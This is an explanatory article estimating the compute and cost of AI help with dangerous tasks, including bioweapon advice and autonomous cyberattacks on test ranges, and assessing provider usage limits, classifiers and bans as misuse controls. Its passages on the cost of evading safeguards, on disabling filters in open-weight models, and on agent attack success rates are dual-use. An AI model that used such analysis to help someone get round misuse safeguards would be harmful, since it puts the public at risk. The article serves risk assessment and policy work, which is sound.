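# The compute cost of AI help with dangerous technical tasks, and whether usage limits can prevent misuse

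## What are uplift, marginal compute cost and usage limits?

Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, can help people with dangerous technical work. A model might explain a step in making a biological weapon or carry out part of a cyberattack itself. How worrying this is depends on how much the model adds to what the person could have done anyway, and on whether anyone can stop the misuse. The companies that run the models meter their use, so if dangerous help takes a lot of computing, they can notice it, cap it or price it out of reach. Help that takes almost no computing will not stand out in usage records, so companies have to look at what people ask and who they are.

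A comment thread on the forum LessWrong contains a blunt statement of the "next to none" view. The thread is under *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, an early 2025 essay about people who might run powerful, freely downloadable models with no safety precautions. One reader commented that free downloads give weaker groups the model but not the computing power to run it on a large scale. Someone replied that clear instructions for a dangerous weapon, and a bit of help with lab errors, require "only a trivial amount of inference compute".

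The commenter gave no figure, though the claim is plausible for the kind of help it describes. It doesn't address what the whole project would cost, including materials, equipment and months of lab work that don't involve a model, or whether the instructions would make any difference to the outcome. People easily confuse these questions, so the terms need some care.

### Tokens, computing and money

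A language model reads and writes text in tokens, units of roughly three quarters of an English word. To process each token, a computer runs a long series of multiplications and additions using the model's parameters, the billions of numerical values set during training. Inference compute is the computation used to run the finished model, and training compute is the computation the developer used to produce it.

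A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about 2*N* operations per token, where *N* is the number of parameters in use, and training takes about 6*ND*, where *D* is the number of tokens in the training text. For a hypothetical model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, training takes about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. An exchange of 2,000 tokens, including both question and answer, takes about 4 × 10¹⁴. The developer could serve about 15 billion such exchanges before inference used as much compute as training. The rule is crude, because very long inputs take more compute per token and it ignores failed training runs, but an error of two or three times would still leave the ratio in the billions.

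The marginal compute cost, the small number in this comparison, is the extra inference compute, or its price, for one more answer or one more attempt at a task. It excludes training, because the developer has already paid for that regardless of whether anyone asks another question. A commenter on the blog of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued that a single training run can take the world from nobody having a capability to anyone with the model's parameters being able to run it many times over. This argument is based on the structure of the costs rather than on measurement, but the arithmetic above is consistent with it.

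Computing is a physical quantity, and turning it into money takes two more steps. The provider's cost covers chips, electricity, buildings, staff, hardware that sits idle between peaks, and safety checks. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) explains that the company's classifiers, models that screen conversations for violations, must process trillions of tokens while adding as little computing as possible. A compute bill can differ greatly from the full cost. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, headlines compared a training cost of about $6 million with about $100 million for OpenAI's o1. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* recounts that this contrast did not hold up under a closer analysis that included spending on chips and research.

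The price is what the customer pays, and it can be well above or below the provider's cost. A subscriber on a flat monthly fee pays nothing extra for each question until a quota runs out. A business that connects its own software to a model usually pays by the token, while someone running a downloaded model pays for hardware and power. A would-be misuser often also faces a safeguard evasion cost, which is the time or money it takes to get a given number of harmful requests answered despite the provider's safeguards. If the provider's model refuses a request, the answer can take a lot of time or money to obtain even when generating it takes little compute.

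### Uplift depends on the comparison

Uplift is the improvement in a person's chance of success, speed or quality with a model, compared with the same person using the other resources available. For chance of success one can write it as

uplift = P(success with the model and other resources) − P(success with other resources alone)

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and most disagreements about uplift are about what that baseline should include. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a novice (a person with little or no training in the field) completes some task 5% of the time with textbooks, 10% with internet search, 14% with last year's model, 15% with a free downloadable model and 16% with the newest commercial one. The newest model's uplift is then 11 percentage points over textbooks, 6 over search, 2 over last year's model and 1 over the free one. All four figures are correct, so someone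 could alarm an audience by saying that the model more than triples a novice's chances compared with textbooks, or reassure it by saying that the model improves them by about 7% compared with the free one.

The right baseline depends on the decision. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know what the release adds to what is already available, so its baseline should include older and free models. A government asking whether AI as a whole has made attacks easier needs to compare AI with web search and textbooks. Users of the company's comparison often overlook that if each release adds a little uplift over the one before, each can look harmless while the total uplift grows.

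Open-weight models keep raising the baseline against which uplift is measured. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on governing such models, defines them as systems whose parameters anyone can freely download and adapt, and notes that nobody can recall them after release. Any ability an open-weight model has therefore stays in the baseline permanently. The best open models have also tended to follow the best closed ones fairly closely. The 2025 LessWrong essay cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the lag is about one year, with a range of 5 to 22 months. A February 2026 follow-up by the same author, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, puts the recent lag at 6 to 12 months. If that pattern holds, a closed model's uplift over free alternatives lasts roughly a year.

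The baseline can rise without a new release, so an uplift figure needs a date as well as a baseline. Another comment under the 2025 essay gives the example of Llama-3-405B, an open-weight model that Meta published in July 2024. By February 2025, developers could cheaply retrain it on about a thousand worked examples to reason at length before answering, which nobody could do when it was released.

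A claim about uplift must also specify the kind of person being helped. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* quotes at length a passage in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries mostly about unskilled attackers whom a model could guide through work that now takes a trained virologist. A trained virologist would gain less from the same help, or the gain would be in speed. What counts as "available" also depends on the person, since a fact in a journal article is available mostly only to people who know which article to open and can understand it.

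Test scores are a poor measure of uplift. The same post cites a benchmark of knowledge relevant to weapons of mass destruction, on which o1 scored around 87% and human experts 60%. This is evidence about what the model knows, but it yields no uplift figure because no person attempted a task in that test, with or without the model. Anthropic lists "uplift testing" among its pre-release checks for biological, chemical and other high-risk areas, which it runs with government bodies and private firms, but its 2025 post does not specify the baseline.

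Uplift and compute cost can vary independently. A model may use as many tokens to repeat a textbook paragraph as to work out why an experiment failed, but only the second is likely to change what the person can do. The amount of compute used is therefore not evidence of how useful or dangerous the help was.

### Advice and agent runs

The LessWrong comment was about advice, in which the model answers questions and a person does the work. In an agent run, the model uses tools and carries out many steps itself, such as writing a program, running it, reading the error and trying again. The two need separate compute estimates because different factors determine how many tokens they use.

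When a person uses AI for advice, the pace is limited by how fast they can ask questions, read the answers and try them out. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for eight hours gets through 120,000 words, or about 160,000 tokens, and few people could read technical material that fast all day. Many current models also generate hidden reasoning before they answer, which can multiply the token count several times but doesn't increase the number of questions one person can get through.

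An agent run has no such ceiling. At each step, the model typically rereads the record of everything it has done so far. If each step adds 1,000 tokens to the record, 200 steps involve reading 1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 200) tokens, about 20 million, although the finished record is only 200,000 tokens long. Providers store intermediate results to avoid repeating most of that work, so the cost in dollars rises more slowly than the number of tokens read. It still rises, however, and long runs can reach millions or billions of tokens. The operator can also start many runs at once without hiring anyone.

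For this reason, evaluators usually give an agent a token budget, the largest number of tokens it may read and write in one attempt. They also need to count failed attempts. Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed, so if each attempt costs $10 and one in fifty works, the cost per success is $500. This is harder to calculate when the AI gives a person advice, because success depends on the person's manual skill and patience, and failed attempts mostly use up time and materials.

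Advice and work done by agents can be hard to separate in practice. A person might take advice on lab work in the morning and have an agent analyse the data in the afternoon. But an average of the compute used for both would not be accurate for either, and even if instructions take little compute to generate, the same may not be true of an agent that works for days on a network intrusion.

### What usage limits count, and what they are for

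A usage limit is any rule a provider sets on who may use a model, how much, or how fast. Some limits apply regardless of the content of a request, while others depend on what the user asks for or who the user is.

| Limit | What it counts or checks | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Requests or tokens per minute | Speed of use | Rationing capacity at busy moments |
| Daily or weekly quota | Total use over a period | Sharing out capacity, especially on flat-fee plans |
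| Spending cap | Money | Avoiding runaway or unpaid bills |
| Flag-based limit | Requests that look suspicious | Preventing misuse |
| Ban | A record of violations | Preventing misuse |
| Identity check | Who the user is | Deterring misuse and fraud, making bans stick |
| Trusted access | The user's credentials and purpose | Keeping risky capabilities open to vetted specialists |

The top three rows are volume caps, which limit requests, tokens or spending whether or not the use is harmful. They also reduce the damage from a stolen account or heavy automated traffic.

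When providers describe how they fight misuse, they point to other tools. OpenAI's guidance for developers, introduced with GPT-5, sets out a flag-based limit, which counts requests judged suspicious and leads to blocking, suspension or a ban. The company sorts requests by risk level. If a customer organisation repeatedly reaches the high levels, OpenAI returns an error and sends a warning email. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. OpenAI currently applies these restrictions to suspicious biological or chemical activity. Only flagged requests count towards the threshold, so a customer could send millions of harmless ones without getting closer to it.

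OpenAI recommends, but does not require, that developers attach a "safety identifier" to each request, a stable code for the individual user, so that it can avoid cutting off a whole organisation because of one user. The company can then delay that user's answer while it runs more checks, or block the code in a high-confidence case. OpenAI asks developers to scramble email addresses or account names before sending them, so it can tell which requests came from the same user without learning who that user is. Developers are responsible for keeping blocked users from opening new accounts.

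The same guidance directs life-science users to a special access programme for a less restricted version of the service. This is trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that the provider blocks for others. A vaccine researcher and a would-be attacker can send very similar questions, so the flags also catch legitimate work, and trusted access exists for this reason.

Anthropic describes a similar series of enforcement measures. When its classifiers detect a likely violation, the company can add instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply. It responds to repeated or severe violations with warnings and then account termination, and it uses separate defences to block the creation of fraudulent accounts. The company can also disable a single capability. Before launching a tool that lets Claude operate a computer, it found that the tool could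 help generate and distribute spam, so it added an option to disable the tool for accounts that show signs of misuse.

Neither company lists a plain volume cap among these measures. Anthropic says its investigators compare unusual spikes in an account's activity with typical patterns of use, and high volume prompts them to look more closely at what the account is doing. They also summarise many interactions together to catch abuse that no single message would reveal, such as an automated influence campaign. Someone who needs only a few dozen answers would produce no spike, so stopping them depends on whether the classifiers recognise the questions.

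All of these limits also depend on a provider controlling the user's access to the model. *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks* points out that a person who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can switch off any filter, and the developer has no account to suspend or traffic to monitor.

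## How much compute does it take to give advice on a dangerous task?

The LessWrong commenter who called the compute behind weapons advice trivial gave no number, but a rough estimate is easy to make. The compute needed for an answer depends on the model and on how much it reads and writes, and hardly at all on the subject, so the estimate can use a harmless example. A long consultation about repairing an old boiler takes about as much compute as an equally long one about something harmful.

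### Two formulas

The first formula is the rule of thumb for inference given earlier:

computation ≈ 2 × active parameters × tokens

The 2 stands for one multiplication and one addition per parameter. "Active" matters because many large models are now mixtures of experts, in which part of the network consists of separate blocks and each token passes through only a few of them. A model with a trillion parameters may use only a few per cent of them on any one token.

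The second formula gives the price to a customer who pays by the token:

price = input tokens × input rate + output tokens × output rate

Input is everything the model processes, including the earlier conversation and any documents the user attaches. Output is everything it generates, including hidden reasoning. Output usually costs several times more per token than input, although the first formula counts them equally. A chip can process many input tokens at once, but the model must generate output one token at a time, and the chip must fetch the active parameters from memory again for each token.

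Real bills include more types of charge. *PCF All The Way Down* (2026), a paper that includes accounts of the AI work behind it, multiplies the number of tokens in each class by the rate for that class, then adds the results. For OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, it lists rates per million tokens of $2.00 for fresh input, $0.20 for input the provider has already stored, $2.50 for storing new input and $10.00 for output. Repeated input therefore costs a tenth as much as fresh input, which matters a lot in a long conversation because the model rereads the same material at every turn.

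### A consultation of 1,000 exchanges

Suppose someone consults a model 1,000 times about the boiler. Each time, the model reads 20,000 tokens (the question, the conversation so far and some pages of a manual) and writes 2,000. In total, it reads 20 million tokens and writes 2 million.

Xataka's *La Ley de Moore se queda corta*, a Spanish trade-press article, gives the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 as $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. At those rates, the consultation costs $120 ($80 for input and $40 for output), or 12 cents an exchange. At the GPT-6 Sol rates it would cost $60. If 18,000 of the 20,000 input tokens in each exchange were repeats charged at the stored rate, and the provider stored the other 2,000 each time, the $60 bill would drop to about $29. That is a best case, because providers delete stored results after a while, and someone who comes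 back the next day may pay the full rate again.

This calculation assumes a model with 49 billion active parameters. Anthropic does not publish the size of Opus 5.5, so this figure and the $120 may not describe the same model. The formula gives 2 × 49 billion × 22 million, or about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, can do at most about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision that models often use, but in practice it spends much of its time waiting for data. At 35% utilisation, a single H100 would finish the arithmetic for all 1,000 exchanges in under two hours.

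However, a single H100 could not run a model this large. The chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the whole model has to be in memory even if each token uses only a small part of it. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes and so needs at least 13 chips. A provider shares these chips among many customers at once, so one consultation still uses only a couple of chip-hours. Someone who rented the same chips for one conversation would leave them idle most of the time and pay for far more than a couple of chip-hours.

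The 35% figure is also high for the writing stage. If the chip reached only 3.5% while writing, the total would rise from about 1.7 hours to about 3 hours.

### How far the answer moves

Most of these inputs are guesses, so it makes sense to change them a lot.

| Assumption | Tokens | Price | Time on one H100 at 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 22 million | $120 | 1.7 hours |
| 100 exchanges | 2.2 million | $12 | 10 minutes |
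| 10,000 exchanges | 220 million | $1,200 | 17 hours |
| 20,000 tokens written per exchange | 40 million | $480 | 3 hours |
| Model and token rates ten times smaller | 22 million | $12 | 10 minutes |
| Model and token rates ten times larger | 22 million | $1,200 | 17 hours |
| 10,000 exchanges with the larger model | 220 million | $12,000 | 7 days |

The assumption of 2,000 written tokens is probably the weakest in the original example, because it leaves little room for hidden reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026), a study of how context affects the length of models' reasoning, found that reasoning traces were typically about 5,000 to 30,000 generated tokens per question on mathematics, science and programming benchmarks. If every exchange used that many tokens, the Opus bill would be between $180 and $680. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) reports that hidden reasoning made up a median of 94.7% of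 the cost across its reasoning-enabled runs. If the example's 2,000 tokens were only the visible part of the answer, and hidden reasoning made up 94.7% of the output, the bill would be about $835. That is likely too high for a consultation, because many benchmark questions need only a short final answer, which raises the hidden share. The same paper found lower shares where the final answers were wordy.

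A buyer can't tell from listed prices which model will cost less to use. *The Price of Thinking* (2026) cites a finding that the model with the lower listed price actually cost more in roughly a third of 336 comparisons. Repeating the same question could also produce quite different bills.

Some models cost much less to use than those in the table. *Reasoning Shift* lists rates for several smaller or open models rented through an online marketplace. At those rates, the 1,000 exchanges would cost about $17 on Kimi K2 Thinking and just over $1 on gpt-oss-120b, before any extra reasoning, though the advice might also be worse. Running such a model on one's own hardware changes the costs again and means no provider is involved, which is a separate problem.

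The figures at the top of the table are harder to reach than those at the bottom, because a person has to read the answers. At 250 words a minute, the 2 million output tokens in the original example would take 100 hours to read. With 10,000 exchanges, reading alone would take 1,000 hours, or about six months of full-time work. This limit doesn't apply to hidden reasoning, which nobody reads, so a consultation that used a very large amount of compute would have to involve long hidden reasoning on each question.

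### The rest of the attempt

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) sets out how a developer might argue that its safeguards keep the risk from misuse low. Its example is a lone novice with less than $30,000 available. That figure is a ceiling on what the person can spend, not an estimate of what an attempt costs. The $120 consultation would use 0.4% of the money, and the $1,200 versions would each use 4%. The person would have to think hard about the AI bill only in the last row of the table, where it reaches 40%.

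Time is a bigger constraint than money. Clymer and colleagues count something as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it, and they note that it may take months. Their hypothetical developer also relies on an expert judgement that a novice would gain nothing from more than three answered harmful requests a day. At that pace, a novice could make 42 requests in two weeks, which would cost about $5 at the Opus rates in the example, or about 540 in six months, for $65. Reaching 1,000 would take eleven months. The limit of three is an assumption in a worked example, so it is weak evidence, and a person would presumably ask many harmless questions too. But if it's anywhere near right, 1,000 exchanges is a generous allowance.

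The risk model of Clymer and colleagues has no term for compute. They assume that the assistant affects the risk only through the time an attempt takes, and they measure the difficulty of evading safeguards in extra hours. A person would use tokens during some of those hours, since a model processes a request before refusing it. If a novice had to make ten tries for each useful answer, the token bill might rise tenfold, to $1,200, which the novice could still afford. Having to spend ten times as many hours at the keyboard would be a much bigger deterrent.

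The $120 pays only for text. It doesn't reduce the cost of equipment, materials and failed attempts unless the advice prevents some failures, and only experiments with real people can show whether it does.

### Which way the price is moving

Any dollar figure here will go out of date. Researchers agree that reaching a fixed level of AI ability is getting cheaper, but their estimates of how quickly vary widely.

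Epoch AI reports the steepest recent fall in cost. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or a factor of 13 a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give an example from GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series reached a certain score for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 a question. Costs fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, by 66% a quarter on average, and two years later they fall by 32% a quarter.

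Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, also count the tokens a model uses to finish a benchmark, and they find a slower decline. For models on the frontier of price and performance between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. They say their estimate is lower than earlier ones partly because those used the price per token. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* also uses the price per token, and reports that it fell more than tenfold, at equal performance, between April 2023 and March 2025. Newer models often reason at greater length, so the cost of a task can fall more slowly than the price per token, or not fall at all.

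Per-token measures do not always show the faster fall. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) finds a much slower decline in the price per token. He fitted a regression to thousands of listed prices, using benchmark scores to measure each model's capability, to see how the price per token changed with capability held constant. It fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with an interval from 10% to 59%, but didn't fall at all over the last seven months. His data did not establish any decline in the price per completed task.

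After one more year, the $120 consultation would cost about $9 at Epoch AI's rate, $12 to $24 at the rate in *The Price of Progress*, and $72 at Zhu's. Much of the gap arises because Zhu tracks the whole range of models on sale, while the other two studies track the cheapest way to reach a given score. This can't explain the whole gap, because when Zhu tracks only the cheapest listing above a fixed level of capability, the price still falls by just 37% or 57% a year, depending on the level. His method also misses the savings when a new model needs fewer tokens for the same job. Zhu notes that his per-task data cannot test Epoch AI's result. They rely on token counts from a single measurement in mid-2026, applied to earlier months, and cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch AI's cost frontier.

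A measure based on the cheapest adequate model seems appropriate for someone who wants advice that is just good enough, but it also exaggerates the trend. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese article on Epoch AI's report, explains that the method assumes a user who keeps switching to the cheapest option, and that developers may train models to do well on particular tests. The five benchmarks cover mathematics, science questions, chess and other puzzles, but none measures whether a model can talk a beginner through practical work.

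Price and computation also don't necessarily fall at the same rate. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, Gundlach and colleagues attribute about a factor of 3 a year of the fall in price to better algorithms, which need fewer operations for the same result. The rest of the fall doesn't reflect fewer operations. Zhu also warns that subsidies and strategic pricing may put list prices far from cost.

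The newest models, by contrast, are getting more expensive to use. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running frontier models through a benchmark has risen by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* offers part of an explanation: recent training methods let models tackle harder tasks largely by making good use of longer outputs. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI faces pricing reckoning as token volume explodes 25-fold* (2026) reports a smaller increase on a standard set of tests, from $3.14 per task for Claude Fable 5 to $3.69 for Fable 5.1, despite a 75% cut in one of Fable 5.1's rates.

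The disagreement matters little for advice, because next year's bill, whether $9 or $72, is tiny next to the novice's $30,000 and months of work.

### Whether more thinking buys better advice

The estimates so far are based on the assumption that a modest number of tokens per question is enough. If advice kept improving as a model used more tokens, the best advice could take a lot of compute even though ordinary advice took little.

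The closest evidence comes from *More compute, more capability* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI gave frontier models much larger token budgets than usual on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. In software engineering, performance rose by about 25% when the budget went from 1 million tokens to 10 million. The healthcare test was HealthBench, which scores a model's replies in health conversations against criteria that doctors wrote. Every model plateaued on it within its usual budget.

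AISI suggests that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running the code it has written. Suppose a model solves a problem on 20% of its attempts. If it makes ten independent attempts and can recognise a correct answer, its chance of success is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%. If it can't tell which answer is correct and picks one at random, its chance is still 20%.

Taking a majority vote among the attempts doesn't reliably solve this problem. Voting favors the answer the model gives most often, so on a yes-or-no question that the model gets right 40% of the time, the majority of eleven independent attempts will be right only 25% of the time. Longer reasoning within a single attempt can catch a contradiction or a calculation error, but it can't supply a fact that the model never learned and can't look up.

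*The Reasoning Tax* found a similar pattern on GPQA Diamond, where raising GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort increased hidden reasoning from 76.7% to 85.5% of the cost. Across the paper's tests, higher effort often brought only small gains in accuracy.

Advice on laboratory work might level off in the same way, because it resembles HealthBench in two respects. The model depends on a person's description of a physical situation it can't inspect, and it gets no quick signal that its answer was wrong. A biologist may need days to find out whether a suggested change worked, and a beginner may misreport what happened. In the meantime, the model could use another million tokens on the question without getting any new information about what is in the tube.

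But this comparison calls for caution because AISI did not test laboratory advice. The HealthBench plateau may also come partly from the scoring, since the score stays the same if longer reasoning improves a reply in ways the doctors' criteria don't mention. AISI treats the link between feedback and the value of extra compute as an open question.

Another of its results points the other way. On Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions, raising the budget to as much as 5 million tokens improved performance by about 22%. Many of those questions are mathematical, so a model can often check a candidate answer against the conditions of the problem. But they have written answers, and in that respect they are more like advice than software engineering. At the Opus rates, 5 million tokens would cost between $20 and $100, depending on how many were output. A novice with $30,000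 could easily afford that for a few dozen difficult questions. Doing it for all 1,000 would cost $20,000 to $100,000, which is at least two-thirds of the novice's money.

Laboratory advice probably involves both kinds of question. With the right tools, a model can check a unit conversion, a statistical analysis or a claim about what a published paper reports, so extra compute might well help with these. It has much less information for working out why a particular attempt failed. The person can try the model's suggestion and report the result, but each round then takes as long as the experiment, however many tokens the model has available.

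## How much compute does it take when the model carries out the task itself?

An agent attacking a computer can run a command, read the result within seconds and try something else, so it can make good use of far more tokens than someone trying out advice in a laboratory. Most of the measurements also come from computer security, where researchers can build a target, let an agent attack it and have software record whether the attack succeeded.

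### Two kinds of test

In a capture-the-flag task, researchers hide a short string of text, the flag, in a system that has a deliberate weakness. The agent has to find the weakness, exploit it and submit the flag. AISI's suite ranges from tasks for people with a technical background but little security experience to tasks for specialists with ten years of security experience. Each task tests one skill in isolation.

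A cyber range is a simulated network that the agent has to attack from start to finish. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a range called The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The steps must be completed in order, so an agent that gets stuck on one never reaches the later ones.

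An attempt ends when the agent succeeds or its token budget runs out. The budget normally covers everything the model reads and writes, including hidden reasoning and the record of its own work, which counts again each time the model rereads it. A capture-the-flag task gives no partial credit, so an agent that was one command away from the flag scores the same as one that made no progress. Some testers set the limit in dollars instead. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) stop any attempt that exceeds its cost cap and count it as a failure.

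Long attempts also produce more text than a model can read at once. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) had the model replace the older part of its record with a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Without a method like this, a budget of tens of millions of tokens would be of little use.

### Success rises with the logarithm of the budget

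In March 2026, AISI and Irregular, a company that tests AI models on security tasks, published a study of AI agents given much larger budgets than usual. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, frontier models released since November 2025 could productively use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than evaluators typically set. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget was raised from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

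AISI's success rates rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, which means that each doubling added about the same number of percentage points:

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(token budget)

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is a 25-fold increase in tokens, or about 4.6 doublings, so if every doubling adds the same amount, each adds about 5.4 percentage points. The next 5.4 points would take another 50 million tokens per attempt, and the 5.4 after that another 100 million. This pattern can only hold over a limited range, since no success rate can exceed 100%.

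The runs were cheap despite these large budgets. At the 50-million limit, an AISI run cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. Irregular's runs averaged from under $1 on easier challenges to as much as $20 on most of the hard ones, and a few challenges came close to $100.

Average performance can rise smoothly even when performance on individual tasks jumps abruptly. AISI suggests that the curve rises steadily because each increase in the budget lets the model complete another group of tasks. An attacker with one particular task in mind might therefore fail with a budget of 10 million tokens but succeed with a slightly larger one.

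McFadyen and colleagues examined ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 on 71 of AISI's capture-the-flag tasks, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. The threshold for "still improving" was low, at 1 percentage point per tenfold increase in tokens. The newer models solved harder tasks, did so more consistently, and tended to need fewer output tokens for a given task. The number of tokens a task requires therefore depends partly on the model, and it can fall.

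### What one success costs

A success rate alone is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an attacker who can keep trying. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* illustrates this with two of its own challenges. A leading model solved the first in only 1.7% of attempts, but each attempt cost $3.81 on average, so the cost per success was $3.81 ÷ 0.017, or $224. On the second, the model succeeded 4.16% of the time at $40.18 an attempt, or $965 per success. Irregular argues that evaluators should treat such challenges as practically solved.

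The $224 is an average, and an unlucky attacker would pay more. If attempts are independent, spending $224 gives about a 63% chance of at least one success, and a 95% chance takes about $670. The estimates may also be imprecise. Irregular doesn't give the number of attempts, but one success in 24 would produce the 4.16% success rate. If that was the sample, a 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from about 0.1% to 21%, and the cost per success could be from $190 to $38,000.

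Cost per success also depends on when the operator gives up on each attempt. Suppose an operator makes 100 attempts at a task and stops each one at a fixed spending limit.

| Limit per attempt | Successes | Total cost | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| $5 | 20 | about $460 | $23 |
| $20 | 25 | about $1,620 | $65 |

With a $1 limit, nearly every attempt ends before the agent has had time to do the work, and the operator pays for 99 failures to get one success. Raising the limit to $5 lets many attempts finish. Most of those still running after that have gone wrong, and at $20 the operator pays to prolong them to get five more successes. On their difficult challenges, AISI and Irregular also found that the cost per success fell and then rose as the limit increased.

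The lowest point is where another dollar spent on the current attempt stops being more likely to produce a success than a dollar spent on fresh attempts. A sensible attacker would stop at about that point and start again, even if a larger budget per attempt would raise the success rate further.

Kassianik and colleagues provide a real example of the rising part. They ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, three times on each of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, and then worked out what would have happened under a lower spending cap. With a cap of $0.80 an attempt, the model succeeded 76.1% of the time and each success cost about $0.34. With a cap of $2.10, it succeeded 86.4% of the time and each success cost about $0.48. The additional successes cost about $1.50 apiece. (The paper's own figures per solved challenge are three times as high, because it divides the cost of all three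 rounds by the number solved in an average round.)

### Longer tasks take more tokens

The length of a task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, gives a rough idea of how many tokens an agent will need. AISI reported in July 2026 that the relationship follows a power law:

tokens needed ≈ *c* × (human time)^*k*, with *k* between about 0.7 and 1.0

With an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person ten times as long needs ten times as many tokens. With an exponent of 0.7, it needs about five times as many. AISI fitted the relationship to 78 of its own capture-the-flag tasks and 211 software tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete. For each task, it used the successful run with the fewest tokens by any model. Because the pattern holds even for these runs, AISI thinks the work itself requires a minimum number of tokens, and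 that waste alone doesn't explain why agents use more on long tasks.

AISI's rough figures for this relationship are thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These fit the exponent only loosely. A 40-hour week is 2,400 minutes, so the week-long task should take 2,400 times as many tokens as the minute-long one if the exponent is 1, and only about 230 times as many if it is 0.7. Even with an exponent of 1, the week-long task would reach a billion tokens only if the minute-long task took more than 400,000.

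Other results suggest that the magnitudes for long tasks may be too high for the best models, at least in security. No model that AISI tested completed The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of expert time, and at the same rate a week's work would take 60 million. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports an even lower ratio. Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, solved all six of the longest capture-the-flag tasks on every attempt with a limit of 2.5 million tokens, although AISI estimates that each would take an expert at least eight hours. By contrast, AISI cites a test by Epoch AI in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding an existing program, which would have taken a human engineer weeks.

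The fitted exponent could also be too low. A task appears in the data only if some agent solved it within its token limit, so the data exclude long tasks that need more tokens and keep those that need unusually few. The run that used the fewest tokens out of many also understates how many a typical run needs. AISI describes the variation around the trend as significant, and it has tested only security and software tasks.

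The same AISI work shows that models appear able to do much longer tasks when they have a larger token budget. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it would complete four times out of five. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on capture-the-flag tasks from about 2 hours to about 14. One recent model's horizon went from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours.

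A 20-fold increase in tokens thus raised the task length about sevenfold. If tokens were the only obstacle, the power law would predict at least a 20-fold increase in length, so reliability on long tasks must also depend on something else. The 14-hour figure also exceeds the longest task in the suite, which takes 12 hours. The 2-hour figure is hard to reconcile with Mythos Preview's perfect record on the eight-hour tasks at the same budget, unless it describes a trend fitted across several models rather than the best one. Both figures are better evidence that the budget matters than of how much it matters.

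### The bill for a simulated attack

AISI allows up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* prices runs of that length for four models at each developer's advertised rates.

| Model | Cost of a 100-million-token run | Progress on The Last Ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about $85 | 16 of 32 steps on average |
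| Claude Opus 4.5 | about $85 | about as far as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | about $46 | stalls around step 11 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (open-weight) | $1.19 | less far than the other three |

The two open-weight figures are estimates, because AISI rented those models from other companies, whose prices may differ. DeepSeek's attack cost very little but was less successful. However, DeepSeek V4-Pro was also much cheaper than Opus 4.5 on capture-the-flag tasks that both models solved every time, at $0.28 per task compared with $12.50.

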